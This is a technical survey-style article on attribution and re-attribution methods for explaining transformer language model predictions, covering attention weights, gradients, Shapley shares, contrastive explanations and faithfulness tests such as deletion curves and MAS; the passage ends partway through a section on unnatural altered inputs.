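# Re-attribution methods for explaining transformer predictions by reassigning token importance

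## Token importance scores and why they need reassigning

Re-attribution methods aim to explain why a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, produced a particular output. They start from attribution scores, which are numbers that estimate how much each token (a word or piece of a word) mattered to that output. The scores that are easiest to obtain often assign importance to the wrong token. A re-attribution method therefore takes the importance first given to a token or internal position and reassigns it to the tokens it came from. Papers call this redistribution, propagation or recursive attribution; "re-attribution" refers to all of them here.

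People who rely on a model's answer want to know which parts of the text it was based on. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that mentions a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. The names are the candidate answers, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which role is relevant. Good importance scores should be high for both the names and the phrase. Such scores are hard to get from the model's own numbers because of how a transformer computes.

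### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each token generated this way therefore becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. The model keeps one vector $x_i$ for each position $i$, and each layer adds its output to that vector through a residual connection, also called a skip connection.

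A layer has two blocks. The attention block is the only place where information moves between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head compares position $i$ with every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned, and $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. Softmax exponentiates the similarities and divides by their total, so the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head then adds to position $i$ the weighted sum

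$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j W_V$ is the value vector of position $j$ and $W_O$ maps it back to full size. So what travels from $j$ to $i$ is a weight multiplied by a vector, and the weight is only half of that product.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second learned matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Because the function is non-linear, processing a sum of contributions is not the same as processing each one separately and adding the results. Before each block, modern models also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then scales and shifts the result by learned amounts. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so the effective size of each contribution depends on the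 others at that position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a logit, an unnormalised score, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax over the logits gives the next-token probabilities. Each block only adds to the running sum, so if we ignore normalisation, a logit is exactly the sum of one term per attention head, one per feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. This breaks the logit down by component, but explaining a prediction by token importance requires a breakdown by input token, and each head's term depends on many input tokens.

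### Direct scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines a feature attribution as a vector that divides the credit or blame for a prediction among the input features, with one real number per feature. For text, the features are tokens, and the prediction is a chosen target $f$, such as the log-probability of one generated token. A direct score is the score a token receives from a single application of a method, before any importance is reassigned. There are three simple direct scores.

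Attention weights are the importance scores that take the least compute, because the model already calculates them when making its prediction. Each earlier token's score is the weight $a_{ij}$ it received from the position where the model made its prediction, averaged over the heads and usually over the layers.

Gradient times input uses the slope of the target with respect to each token's embedding, multiplied by the embedding itself:

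$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

If the model were linear, $s_i$ would be exactly token $i$'s share of the output. But a transformer is far from linear, and the slope describes its behaviour only very near the actual input. Ferrando and colleagues list saturation among the known faults. Where the target has flattened out, the slope is close to zero even for a token that contributed a lot to the target reaching that level.

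Leave-one-out deletes a token, runs the model again and records the change:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Removing a token measures its effect on the prediction, while the gradient only estimates it. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define influence by removal, so a set of tokens influences a response if the response becomes much less likely without them. This method needs a model run for every token, and a sentence with a token missing may be unlike anything in the training data. Removal also fails when information is redundant. If a passage states the same fact twice, deleting either statement changes little, so both score near zero.

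The choice of attribution method matters a good deal in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Where importance gets stuck

In the first layer, the vector at position $j$ is the embedding of token $j$, so an attention weight on that position is a weight on that token. In the next layer, the vector at that position also contains information that attention heads copied from earlier positions. For example, suppose an early head copies information about "not" into the position of "good" in the phrase "not good". If a later head puts 0.9 of its weight on that position, the direct score assigns all 0.9 to "good" and doesn't account for the information copied from "not".

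This gets worse with depth. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the mixing rapidly dissolves token-specific identity, until it is unclear whether a later vector corresponds to a single word in any stable sense. That may be slightly overstated, because the residual connection carries each token's own vector forward, so a position keeps some tie to its own token. *AttCAT*, by Qiang, Pan and colleagues, cites a finding that in BERT, an early transformer for text classification and similar tasks, about three times as much information flows through the residual connection as through the attention heads. This finding also counts against using attention weights as importance scores, because they leave out the larger of the two routes.

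Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is useful for a given position. In trained transformers, much of this weight commonly goes to the first token, separators or punctuation. Such a weight can be large yet have almost no effect, because the head multiplies it by the token's value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less (0.09) than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 (0.5), so some methods also account for the value vector's length.

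Heads also differ in what they attend to. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes that some heads in BERT attend to a fixed positional offset, regardless of the word there. Averaging over heads mixes these with the informative ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, was asked about a football report. Asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, it correctly answered 21 yards and went on to list all three of his field goals. One head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances in the report, but the average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

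Suppose a prompt mentions 3 red pens and 4 blue ones, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7, so there are 7 pens". The second "7" depends mostly on the first, which the model has just generated. Its direct scores might be 0.8 for the first "7" and 0.1 each for the "3" and the "4" in the prompt. These scores describe that one step correctly, but they are nearly useless for explaining where the 7 came from. If the first "7" depends half on the "3" and half on the "4" in the prompt, splitting its 0.8 between them raises each of their scores to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

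Leave-one-out has the same problem. If it deletes the "3" from the prompt but keeps the response text fixed, the model can still copy the final token from "3 + 4 = 7" in the response.

To explain a response with many tokens, people usually apply a base method (the method that supplies the direct scores) to every token under explanation, set the scores on generated tokens to zero and add up the scores on the prompt (Walker and Ewetz, 2025, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*). This discards all the influence that the prompt had through the generated text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the same failure in models that reason about images, where explanations of the final prediction give high scores to the intermediate reasoning and low scores to the visual evidence behind it.

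*Tokengeist* (2026) measures the problem in conversations with many turns. Under direct scoring, the share of true source turns that received any score above zero fell below 20% two steps back from the target. With re-attribution, it stayed above 50% at every depth. On TauBench, one of the two test sets, re-attribution raised recall of the true sources from 18% to 87% when averaged attention supplied the direct scores. Recall alone is weak evidence, because a method that scatters its scores widely will hit more sources by accident. But F1 on the links between turns, which also penalises false hits, rose by 23 to 44 percentage points with averaged attention and with a learned variant of it.

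A better base method could in principle fix the first two problems, but not the third, because the generated token really was the immediate cause.

### The dispute over attention weights

Much of this work goes back to a 2019 argument about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Until then, researchers had often displayed the weights as heatmaps over a sentence and treated the darkly shaded words as the reasons for the prediction.

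Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention measures token importance, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention should produce different predictions. They tested both, mainly on BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that process a sentence in both directions) with a single attention layer on top.

Attention agreed weakly with gradients and leave-one-out. On movie reviews, its rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement) was about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On a newsgroup task, the correlation was close to 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better on all but one of the datasets.

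The second test in "Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the attention weights at random, and the output often barely changed. The paper also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the real ones but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many inputs, it found some close to the maximum possible distance. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but attending to "was" instead gave almost the same prediction. Medical records of diabetic patients were an exception because a few words in them give the diagnosis away, and moving attention off those words did change the result.

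The paper's most useful result for later work came from a control experiment. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on movie reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected the problem was that attention weights are computed over hidden states, which every word may have influenced, but displayed over the original words. This is the mixed-vector problem, and it occurs even in a network with one attention layer.

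In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight in a text classifier to zero, rescaled the others and found that the decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. This is weak evidence against attention weights as importance scores, because losing one word usually won't change a confident classifier's decision when the text contains plenty of other evidence. Serrano and Smith called the evidence from single weights tentatively positive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that attention weights predict the effect of zeroing them, but gradients predict it better.

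Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. A model learns its attention together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the rest of the model and altered them separately for each input, so they never produced a model that would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

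Wiegreffe and Pinter supported this with experiments. On two news datasets, models with attention frozen to equal weights did about as well as ordinary ones (F1 of 0.960 against 0.964 on one), so those datasets could not test whether attention explains predictions: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On movie reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905, against 0.863 with equal weights. Its F1 fell to 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The original weights evidently carry information about which words matter. Still, they were able to train such alternative models on all four of the datasets they kept, and conceded that this should concern anyone looking for the one true explanation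 of a prediction.

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it looks sensible to people, or faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats this distinction as the conceptual resolution of the debate over whether attention explains predictions. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers now generally side with the sceptics and consider raw attention weights unfaithful. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and points out that the early studies mostly concerned classifiers. Its experiments use models that generate text, shifting 16–24% of the attention and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

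It seems settled that attention weights contain a usable signal that a plain reading fails to extract. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found averaged attention quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned one coefficient per head from the measured effects of random deletions. Combined with those coefficients, the same attention weights performed on par with methods that run dozens of deletions for every new input. In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema had instead kept the weights as they were and traced them through all the layers to the input. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the resulting scores correlated better with gradients and with deletion effects than raw attention did.

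## What question the scores answer

Two attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction without either being wrong. Leave-one-out measures how the output changes when a token is removed, while other methods divide the output among the tokens. These quantities differ when one token's effect depends on the others.

Suppose a prompt contains the words "capital" and "France", and the target is the logit of "Paris". In a made-up model, this logit is 8 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 8, because deleting either one reduces the logit to 0. The scores add up to 16, twice the original logit.

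If a method divides the logit into shares, the shares must add up to 8. One common rule starts with both words masked, restores them one at a time and credits each word with the rise that follows. If "capital" is restored first, the logit stays at 0 until "France" is restored, so "France" gets all the credit. In the opposite order, "capital" gets it all. Averaging over the two orders gives each word 4. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from cooperative game theory.

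Shares also depend on the reference. If the reference masks only "France", the whole rise from 0 to 8 comes from restoring "France", and "capital" gets nothing.

| Method | "capital" | "France" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Shares, with a reference that masks both words | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Shares, with a reference that masks only "France" | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error" and work through it for the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. They use Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in a straight line from a reference $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradient along the way:

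$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

If the path starts at $(0, 0)$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ at $(\alpha, \alpha)$ is $\alpha$, so the share of $x_1$ is $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$, and $x_2$ gets the same. If the path starts at $(1, 0)$, the share of $x_1$ is 0 and the share of $x_2$ is 1.

Sarpong and Commey's survey classifies attribution methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the quantity that a method passes backwards through the network. When two methods share few of these choices, we can learn little about the model from their disagreement, because it reflects the choices. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions alongside the scores.

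### Flow, shares and removal effects

An attribution score can describe how information moved inside the model, how the output value divides among the tokens, or what would change if a token were missing.

Attention Flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, belongs to the first kind. It treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow that can pass between the output and the input tokens. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) also use gradients to set the capacities. They prove that their scores are Shapley values, but these values divide the total flow through the network, not the model's output. If "France" received 70% of the flow, we still wouldn't know how much the logit of "Paris" depends on that token. They also found that the original problem often has several maximum flows that give the tokens different scores, so they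 added a term that makes the solution unique.

Shares of the output satisfy completeness, which means that they sum to the difference between the real output and the output for the reference:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Conservation is a similar rule that applies at every layer. If $R_i^{(\ell)}$ is the importance at position $i$ in layer $\ell$, then

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

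If a method starts with the output value and conserves it at every layer, the final token scores sum to that value. Conservation prevents a method from losing importance or counting it twice, but it doesn't determine which tokens should get it. A rule that assigns all the importance to the first token also conserves the total. The conserved total can also differ from the output value. For example, attention weights sum to 1 at each position, so passing them back through the layers conserves a total of 1 whatever the logit is.

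Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness in theory, but *The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) reports large errors on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. The router's choice can switch abruptly along the path from the reference to the input, and gradients don't capture the jump. With 50 steps along the path, the median gap between the summed scores and the actual change in the model's output was 121% of that change. Freezing the router's choice reduced the gap to 37%, and using 200 steps as well reduced it to 17%. Still, when Nguyen removed tokens in order of score, the model's scores ranked them better than random orderings for 91% of targets. The size of the gap was at most weakly related to how well the ranking did, so failing completeness is a poor reason to discard a ranking.

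A removal effect measures how much the model's output changes when the input is changed in a specific way, so it supports a causal claim about the model. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution scores, including all gradient-based ones, don't support such claims without further assumptions. A weakness of removal effects is that they need not sum to anything meaningful.

Neither shares nor removal effects are enough to reconstruct what the model does. Suppose the logit of "Paris" were 8 with at least one of the two words present and 0 with neither. Leave-one-out would give each word 0, while their Shapley shares would be 4 each. The shares would be the same if the model needed both words to reach 8.

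### One token, a response or a choice between tokens

The usual target for a single generated token $y_t$ is $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the text generated so far. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of these terms:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To explain an answer span, such as a name or a number, we sum only over the span's tokens. With gradient methods, the span's scores are then the sums of the scores for its tokens.

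Even for one token, the ranking of prompt tokens depends on whether the scores explain its logit, log-probability or probability. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to all three and found rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between them (1 would mean identical rankings). The logit depends only on the chosen token, while the log-probability also depends on the logits of every competitor. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. At a single point, this multiplication wouldn't change the ranking, but Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points at which the probability differs, so the ranking can change.

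A next-token prediction also settles several things at once, such as part of speech, tense and meaning. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives its highest score to the token just before the prediction. Here that is "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Contrastive explanation asks why the model chose a token $y_t$ instead of a rival $y_f$:

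$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big) \cdot x_i$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. When the rival is "crying", the word "dog" raises the score of "barking". When the rival is "walking", the word "stop" does. Leave-one-out has a contrastive version too, which subtracts a token's effect on the rival from its effect on $y_t$. Contrast also removes the choice between logits and log-probabilities, because the normalising term is the same for both tokens and cancels.

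Yin and Neubig tested this on 12 kinds of grammatical contrast. In "Many teenagers were helping", for example, the word "teenagers" decides that the next word should be "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive scores generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. But the test assumes that the model relies on the word that determines the correct grammatical form, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had earlier asked the same kind of question about text classifiers, namely which label a feature is useful for and against which alternative.

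### The reference, the sign and the unit

A token's absence can mean that we delete it, replace its embedding with zeros or put another token in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token $v$ in the vocabulary that could have stood at position $i$. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(v \mid p_{-i})\, P(r \mid p_{i \to v})}$$

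where $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with $v$ at position $i$, and $P(v \mid p_{-i})$ is the model's own probability for $v$ given the rest of the prompt. The score measures how much more likely the response is when the model sees the token than when it has to infer it from context. In "New York Yankees", "York" should score near zero because the other words give it away. Replacing it with an unrelated word could still change the response a lot. Sarpong and Commey note that filling in fixed values and averaging over values that fit the context agree only when features are independent, and the words of a sentence rarely are.

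$A_i$ is negative when token $i$ makes the response less likely. Attention weights and gradient norms are never negative, so a word that lowered the answer's probability can look the same as one that raised it. Signed scores are more informative but harder to pass on as fractions of a total. For example, scores of 5 and −4 sum to 1, so they would be 500% and −400% of the total. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht avoid this problem in their gradient-based variants by setting negative values to zero, which discards the evidence against the prediction.

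The scores also depend on the unit being scored. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow a source to be a token, a sentence or a paragraph, and MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), also scores parts of a context. Leave-one-out scores for tokens don't add up to the score for their sentence. If "capital" and "France" are in the same sentence, deleting the sentence lowers the logit by 8, although the token scores sum to 16. If the wording is redundant, the token scores may all be zero even though the sentence is essential.

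### Whether generated tokens count as inputs

In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen argues that many disagreements about attribution in language models come from leaving the role of generated tokens unstated. Nguyen therefore asks anyone who reports scores to state five things: the model quantity under study (such as a logit), what stays fixed, which output the scores explain, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score.

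Nguyen's example is a prompt to translate "The dog is black" into French, which the model answers with "Le chien est noir". At least three declarations are reasonable:

| Setting | Target | Tokens that can receive a score | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | log-probability of "noir" | prompt and "Le chien est" | nothing |
| Prompt only | log-probability of "noir" | prompt | "Le chien est" |
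| Whole response | log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | prompt | the French sentence |

Fixed text is still part of the model's input, but the method does not alter or score it. In Nguyen's illustration, most of the importance goes to "Le chien est" in the local setting and to "black" in the prompt-only setting.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading local scores as if they described the influence of the prompt. Suppose a summary contains a name that isn't in the source document. Local scores for that name fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary. Those scores explain only one step, so a reader can't conclude from them that the source played no part.

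Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE with 120 short factual questions. In the local setting, where the reference blanks out the generated text as well as the prompt, generated tokens received 29% of the total absolute score, more than the question (25%). The system prompt received 10%, and formatting tokens received the other 36%. When Nguyen kept the generated text fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two top-five lists shared just over half their tokens on average. Ignoring the scores on generated tokens therefore ranks the prompt tokens differently from keeping the generated text fixed, because blanking out that text changes the context in which the method measures the prompt's gradients.

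These numbers come from one attribution method, mainly one model, and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the 29% may not carry over to long responses. But the argument for declaring the setting doesn't depend on the exact figure. The setting also matters when comparing methods. ContextCite, an earlier method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scores the context for a whole response, while the toolkit Inseq typically scores all preceding text for one token. Nguyen points out that people treat such methods as alternatives even though they measure different things.

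To explain the wrong name in the summary, Nguyen recommends scoring only the source document and keeping the earlier part of the summary fixed. This leaves out any influence the source had through that earlier part. Re-attribution methods aim to include this influence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues separate two tasks that differ in this respect. Context attribution scores parts of a supplied document for their influence on the response, and the top-scoring parts can serve as citations. For models that write out reasoning before they answer, thought attribution scores parts of that reasoning, such as sentences, for their influence on the final response. In the earlier pen example, thought attribution could correctly stop at "3 + 4 = 7", while context attribution would have to reach the "3" and the "4" in the prompt.

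### Whether one number per token is enough

People often read attribution scores as predictions. If "good" has a score of 2 and "fun" has a score of 1, removing both should lower the output by 3. This treats the model as additive, with a weight $w$ for each token and a constant $b$:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer cannot compute an additive function of its tokens, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token. Their proof uses inputs that repeat one token, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". All the value vectors are identical and the attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average is the same for every length. The residual connection also carries forward the same vector.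 The next layer therefore receives identical vectors again, and the argument extends to any depth. The output stays constant as the input grows, whereas an additive model would add $w(\text{perfect})$ for each extra token.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which real models use to encode word order and could in principle reveal the text's length. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't use this information well enough to become additive. To test this, they generated texts from ten words with known weights and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify them. When they repeated "perfect", the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while simple fully connected networks captured the increase in total weight.

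The theorem rules out fixed token weights that predict the output exactly for every possible input. We can still divide the output for any single input into shares, because we can always find numbers that sum to it. An additive approximation may also work well near a particular input, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that linear models often predict the effects of removing parts of a context well.

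Leemann and colleagues propose a model called SLALOM that gives each token two numbers. The value $v$ is the output the token would produce on its own, and the importance $s$ determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Suppose "great" has $v = 3$ and $s = 2$, and "the" has $v = 1$ and $s = -2$. On its own, "the" gives an output of 1. When "great" is also present, "the" has a weight of only 0.018, and the output is 2.96. Removing "the" then raises the output slightly, to 3, even though its value is positive. Leemann and colleagues rank tokens by a single score, $v$ multiplied by $e^s$, which is positive for "the" and so doesn't show this effect.

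When SLALOM was fitted to classifiers of movie and restaurant reviews, it predicted their outputs after the removal of up to ten random tokens with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor. Its advantage was smaller for ranking tokens. In a test that deletes tokens in order of score, its best version only tied on average with SHAP, a widely used additive method that estimates Shapley values. SLALOM's two scores, value and importance, captured somewhat different things. Values agreed much better than importances with the word weights of a simple statistical classifier (a correlation of 0.64 against 0.34). Importances were slightly better at predicting which words human annotators had marked as relevant (0.724 against 0.716, where 0.5 is chance).

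SLALOM gives each token two numbers, but it still cannot represent the example with "capital" and "France". Its output is a weighted average of token values, so if adding either word alone leaves the logit at 0, adding both also leaves it at 0. To represent a pair of words that matter only together, an explanation needs a score for the pair.

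## How faithfulness is tested

Nobody can look up which tokens a model relied on, so attribution scores can't be checked against a known answer. Most tests of faithfulness instead change the input according to the scores and check whether the output changes as expected. Removing a high-scoring token should change the output much more than removing a low-scoring one.

### Removing or keeping the top tokens

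In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures that are now common, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both start from the set $r$ of highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 10%, and compare the model's output $f$ for different versions of the input:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's answer when the top tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. For example, if the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with the full text, 0.4 without the top tokens and 0.7 with only the top tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.2. Some papers rescale sufficiency so that higher is better.

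Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when evidence is redundant. If a passage states a fact twice and the top tokens cover one of the statements, those tokens are sufficient, but removing them barely changes the prediction because the other statement remains. Comprehensiveness is high only if the top tokens cover both statements.

The results also depend on how many tokens count as top tokens. A deletion test avoids this choice by removing tokens in order from the highest score to the lowest and recording the target after each step.

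### Deletion curves, RISE and MAS

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Two attribution methods rank the tokens differently:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under ranking A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability under ranking B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both curves end at 0.1 because all the tokens are gone by then. The area under a curve with $N$ steps and values $p_0, \dots, p_N$ is

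$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{p_0 + p_N}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} p_k\right)$$

This gives (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.37 for ranking A and (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.57 for ranking B. Ranking A is better because its top token is the one that mattered most.

An insertion test instead starts from a blank input and adds the highest-scoring features first, so a good ranking gives a large area under the curve. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) defines both tests for any kind of input, including images and sound. Inserting the $k$ most important of $d$ features gives the same input as removing the $d-k$ least important ones, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out. An insertion test is therefore equivalent to a deletion test that starts with the lowest scores, and it mainly checks whether the low-scoring tokens are unimportant.

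The area under the deletion curve is now called RISE, after an attribution method that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed in a 2018 paper on images, together with the deletion and insertion tests. *Tracing the Evidence* notes that this metric depends only on the order of the tokens. Scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 give the same result as scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 if the tokens are deleted in the same order.

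Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which Walker and colleagues introduced in 2024, also takes the size of the scores into account. At each step, it compares the share of total importance still in the text with the share of the model's response that remains. In a deletion test, any mismatch raises the curve and worsens the score. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, first replaces the response curve with its running minimum, so any rise in the probability partway through the deletions is ignored.

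For example, ranking A's curve, rescaled to run from 1 to 0, has the values 1, 0.375, 0.125 and 0, and its area is 0.33. If the three tokens hold 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the total importance, the importance left in the text follows the same curve, so there is no mismatch. If they instead hold 34%, 33% and 33%, the text still has 66% of the importance after one deletion and 33% after two. These values are 0.285 and 0.205 above the curve, and adding those gaps to it raises the area to 0.50.

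MAS assumes that each token's score should match the drop when the test removes that token, which is a strong assumption when tokens interact. In the earlier example with "capital" and "France", the logit falls from 8 to 0 as soon as either word is removed. The Shapley shares of 4 and 4 still assign half the importance to the remaining word, so MAS penalises them, even though they are the correct split when each word's contribution is averaged over all removal orders. A method that assigned all 8 to the first word removed would get a perfect score.

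RISE and MAS can also rank methods differently. Liang and colleagues compared their method, DeltaTrace, with FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses, on a task in which Qwen3-8B retrieves the values of two keys from a long text. FlashTrace had the better RISE (0.068 against 0.072) but the worse MAS (0.163 against 0.118). DeltaTrace's RISE ranged from 0.03 to 0.43 across their 13 tasks, so RISE values are meaningful only when compared within a task.

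Whether a higher or lower score is better also depends on the test. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) remove 5% of the tokens at a time and record how often the predicted label flips, so a larger area under the curve is better in their deletion results. They chose flips partly because a test based on probabilities should in theory favour Value Zeroing, which scores a token by setting its value vectors to zero and measuring what changes. This is nearly what the deletion test does. But the advantage is only certain for the first token removed, because Value Zeroing, like leave-one-out, changes one token at a time and so misses redundant evidence.

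### Planted evidence and human judgement

Researchers can also plant relevant evidence in the text and check whether it receives high scores. Liang and colleagues insert sentences that each contain a key and a value, then ask the model for some of the values. They measure recall, the fraction of the planted evidence that appears among the top-scoring 10% of eligible tokens. For example, if there are 1,000 eligible tokens and the top 100 include 30 of the 40 tokens in the planted sentences, recall is 75%, whereas a random ranking would get about 10%. The 10% limit keeps a method from raising its recall by giving high scores to tokens throughout the text. Walker and Ewetz use a related measure, attribution coverage.

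Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, also add distractor text that should not receive high scores. They keep only prompts for which the model predicts the same word with and without the distractor. One prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee, adds an irrelevant sentence about a phone call and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city," which the model continues with "Nashville". A good explanation should include "Tennessee" and nothing from the phone call.

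On a small GPT-2 model, the methods scored very differently on these two requirements. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over randomly chosen references, included the cue word in every explanation but avoided the distractor in only 59%. Attention rollout, one of Abnar and Zuidema's ways of tracing attention through the layers, avoided the distractor in 93% of explanations but included the cue word in only 36%. Plain averaged attention did fairly well on both (94% and 71%). A separate search method set the number of tokens in each explanation, and a different number could have changed these figures.

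Planted evidence tests faithfulness only if the model used it. When the planted value is an arbitrary number, the model can't have learned it in training, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the planted sentence. If the question is about real people or places, the model may have learned the answer in training. Faithful importance scores for the passage could then be low, and the test would count them as a failure.

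Agreement with human judgement is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned that reviews mentioning a certain director are usually positive. A faithful method gives the director's name a high score, but human annotators would mark "moving" and "beautifully acted" instead. The method would score lower for exposing the kind of shortcut that people want explanations to reveal. For this reason, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that datasets for testing faithfulness should not include human labels of important words.

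### When the altered text is unnatural

In deletion tests, as in leave-one-out, the output may change because the altered text is strange, even if the removed words didn't matter. BERT learned to handle mask tokens during training, but models trained only to predict the next token did not.

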